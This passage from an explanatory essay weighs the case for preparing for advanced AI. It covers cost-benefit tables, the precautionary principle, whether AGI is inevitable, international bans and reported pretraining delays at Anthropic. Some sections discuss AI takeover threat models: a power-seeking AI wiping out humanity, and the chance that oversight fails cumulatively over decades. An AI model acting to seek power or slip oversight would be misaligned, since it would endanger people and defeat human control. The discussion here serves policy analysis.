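| Share of the damage prevented | Saving if AI doesn't stall | Chance of a stall at which the choice flips |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $500 billion | 96% |
| 10% | $100 billion | 80% |
| 5% | $50 billion | 60% |
| 2% | $20 billion | 0% |

In the last row, preparing isn't worth the money even for someone who is nearly certain that AI will succeed. So two people can agree about AI's prospects and still disagree about preparing, if one of them thinks nobody knows how to prepare usefully.

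Expensive measures also need a stronger case than cheap ones. A measure that prevented all the damage but cost $400 billion whether or not AI stalled would be worthwhile only if the chance of a stall were below 60%. Learning to work with AI takes the student little effort and makes sense under almost any forecast, but abandoning a medical degree would be a large loss if AI stalled.

Waiting for clearer evidence before paying for any preparations works if the warning comes early enough, which it didn't for people who relied on Rutherford. Preparations that take a decade have to begin while the evidence is still unclear.

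### Whether this requires preparing for everything

The calculation also depends on the chance that a technology will be built, so it doesn't require preparing for every technology that anyone can imagine. If there were a one-in-a-billion chance that somebody would build a time machine that did $1 trillion of damage, a complete defence against it would be worth $1,000.

The method fails when someone imagines a harm so enormous that it outweighs even a tiny probability. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging and have no agreed solution. But the case for preparing for AI doesn't depend on tiny probabilities. Davidson deliberately ignored how close researchers were and still estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. Someone who instead accepted Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate of 0.4% by 2043 could reasonably refuse to pay for the $20 billion programme, at least if it covered only the years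 until then.

Some people prefer a precautionary principle to a calculation with invented numbers. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, traces the principle to the Rio Declaration of 1992. Under the declaration, governments should not use scientific uncertainty as an excuse to delay "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage. Because the measures must be cost-effective, this version doesn't require preparing for everything either.

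Vredenburgh points out that the principle gives different answers depending on how many decisions one considers together. Suppose each new AI model carries a 0.1% risk of disaster. A government that judges the models one by one may approve them all, because each brings large benefits and very little risk. But a hundred such models carry a combined risk of about 9.5%, which the same government might have refused. Cappelen and colleagues answer that each decision should also consider the later ones it encourages, since a society that depends on AI will find it harder to stop. They agree with her that politicians are unlikely to reason this way.

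### Ingenuity can also make AI safer

If history shows that people tend to overcome obstacles, they might also overcome the problem of making AI safe. This is a fair point against anyone who is optimistic about building AI but assumes without argument that efforts to make it safe will fail.

In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc gives some reasons for hope. Countries have conflicting goals, and powerful ones often seek more power, but that alone doesn't show that they will destroy humanity. Similarly, an AI that wanted some power wouldn't necessarily want enough to wipe people out for it. A father needs money to look after his children, but he doesn't always do best by pursuing more of it. Cappelen and colleagues are sympathetic, and stress that they never called alignment extremely unlikely. But they reply that countries keep the peace partly by threatening one another, which wouldn't work against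 AI vastly stronger than people.

Somebody has to succeed only once to build extremely powerful AI, but surviving it by oversight means avoiding disaster every year. If oversight had a 0.1% chance of failing in any year, the chance of at least one failure would be about 4% over forty years and 63% over a thousand. Engineers made aeroplanes safer by studying crashes, and they can learn from small AI accidents too, but not from an accident that destroys humanity.

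AI could help with the safety work and might reduce the yearly risk faster than new abilities increased it. Cappelen and colleagues expect safety to fall behind at times, because each new ability may create a danger that existing methods don't cover. Nobody knows how often that would happen or how dangerous it would be.

Faith in ingenuity is a poor reason not to prepare, because ingenious people can make AI safer only if somebody employs them to work on it. If they are likely to succeed, the preparations in the calculation prevent more of the damage and are worth paying for even when a stall is more likely.

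### Possible, likely and inevitable

People who find no barrier to human-level AI often then call it inevitable. Something is possible if nothing in nature forbids it, and likely by a certain date if the evidence favours its arrival by then. It is inevitable only if it will happen whatever people decide.

Suppose that each year of research has a 1% chance of producing human-level AI. The chance of success is then less than 10% within ten years, 63% within a century, and more than 99.99% within a thousand years. So a person can consistently believe that human-level AI is unlikely soon and almost certain eventually. But the last figure assumes that people continue the research for a thousand years, because the yearly chance falls to zero if they stop.

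*Steelman arguments against the idea that AGI is inevitable*, by an online writer who thinks AGI is almost inevitable, tries to make the best case for the other side. It begins with the claim that "by default, there is no progress." Technology advances only when enough capable people have the time and money to work on it. The writer suggests that halving the funding for AI could postpone AGI from 2030 to 2060. That delay seems far too long for a single cut. The computing used for training has been growing about fourfold a year, so halving it once would cause a delay of about six months if growth then resumed. A thirty-year delay would require the growth to stop.

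### Stopping by choice

The failed predictions about aeroplanes and atomic power show that people can often do what experts call impossible, but not that they will always choose to do it. Someone could therefore accept every argument that no technical barrier exists and still expect AI to stall because people decide to stop it.

Cappelen and colleagues mention several technologies that people have held back from. Nearly every country has joined the treaty against chemical weapons, though Syria's government used sarin in 2017, four years after joining. Many countries forbid human cloning, and nobody is known to have cloned a person, although Chinese scientists announced in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys. The *Hindenburg* fire of 1937 ended passenger travel by airship, but aeroplanes were already about to replace them.

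Nuclear power is a closer comparison, because it was useful and companies could make money from it. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American companies started almost no new reactors. But two new reactors opened at an existing plant in Georgia in 2023 and 2024, and China built dozens. A country can mostly stop building a useful technology for decades, but other countries may continue.

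These examples offer more encouragement to someone hoping for a twenty-year pause than to someone who needs a permanent ban. Restraint seems to have held best where few people wanted the technology or where they had an alternative. AI is useful to almost everyone, and each developer would gain a great deal by continuing while the others stopped. But the largest models need special chips that very few factories can make, so governments could monitor those chips more easily than they could monitor ordinary software.

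Cappelen and colleagues think an accident might persuade governments to agree on a ban. They point out that a safety measure that prevents a small disaster may also remove the warning that would have prevented a larger one. Vredenburgh objects that a regulator who kept safety rules loose in the hope of an accident would be using the victims merely as a means. In reply to a related criticism, Cappelen and colleagues say they want people to respond to accidents, not cause them.

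Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, would rather rely on workers who lose their jobs to AI, since they might build enough political pressure for an international ban. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this, because protests against machines have usually only delayed them. The Luddites, English textile workers who opposed new machinery in the nineteenth century, failed to stop it. New Jersey is an exception, as drivers there still may not pump their own petrol. But unemployed Americans have little influence over China's AI policy, and a ban in one country might give other countries the lead.

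A ban that failed could also leave people worse off. Grossi describes a case in which governments cut funding for AI research and somebody builds powerful AI anyway, while the methods for controlling it are out of date. Byrnes has a similar worry about a pause on only very large training runs. If human-level AI requires a better method, researchers who can't build larger models may put more effort into finding it.

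If people are confident that technical limits will stall AI, a deliberate halt becomes less likely, because they have no reason to ban dangerous AI that they think is impossible. In a 2024 interview that Cappelen and colleagues quote, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that governments can make companies give up profits in an emergency, but that "right now, we don't have an emergency."

By autumn 2026 Amodei was calling for a slowdown. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. According to StanislavKrym (2026), who quotes the announcement in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei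 called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff to alignment and related work. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that the company will now wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones. These decisions show that a leading developer can slow down without waiting for its rivals, even though it loses something by doing so.

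One company's delay needn't slow AI as a whole by six weeks, though, because its rivals can keep working on their own models. Amodei wants other companies to delay too, Gangwar reports. But he also thinks American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, so a long pause by the Americans alone could end their lead. AI as a whole would be delayed by the full six weeks only if the other leading developers also stopped and Anthropic suspended the rest of its research as well as the training run.
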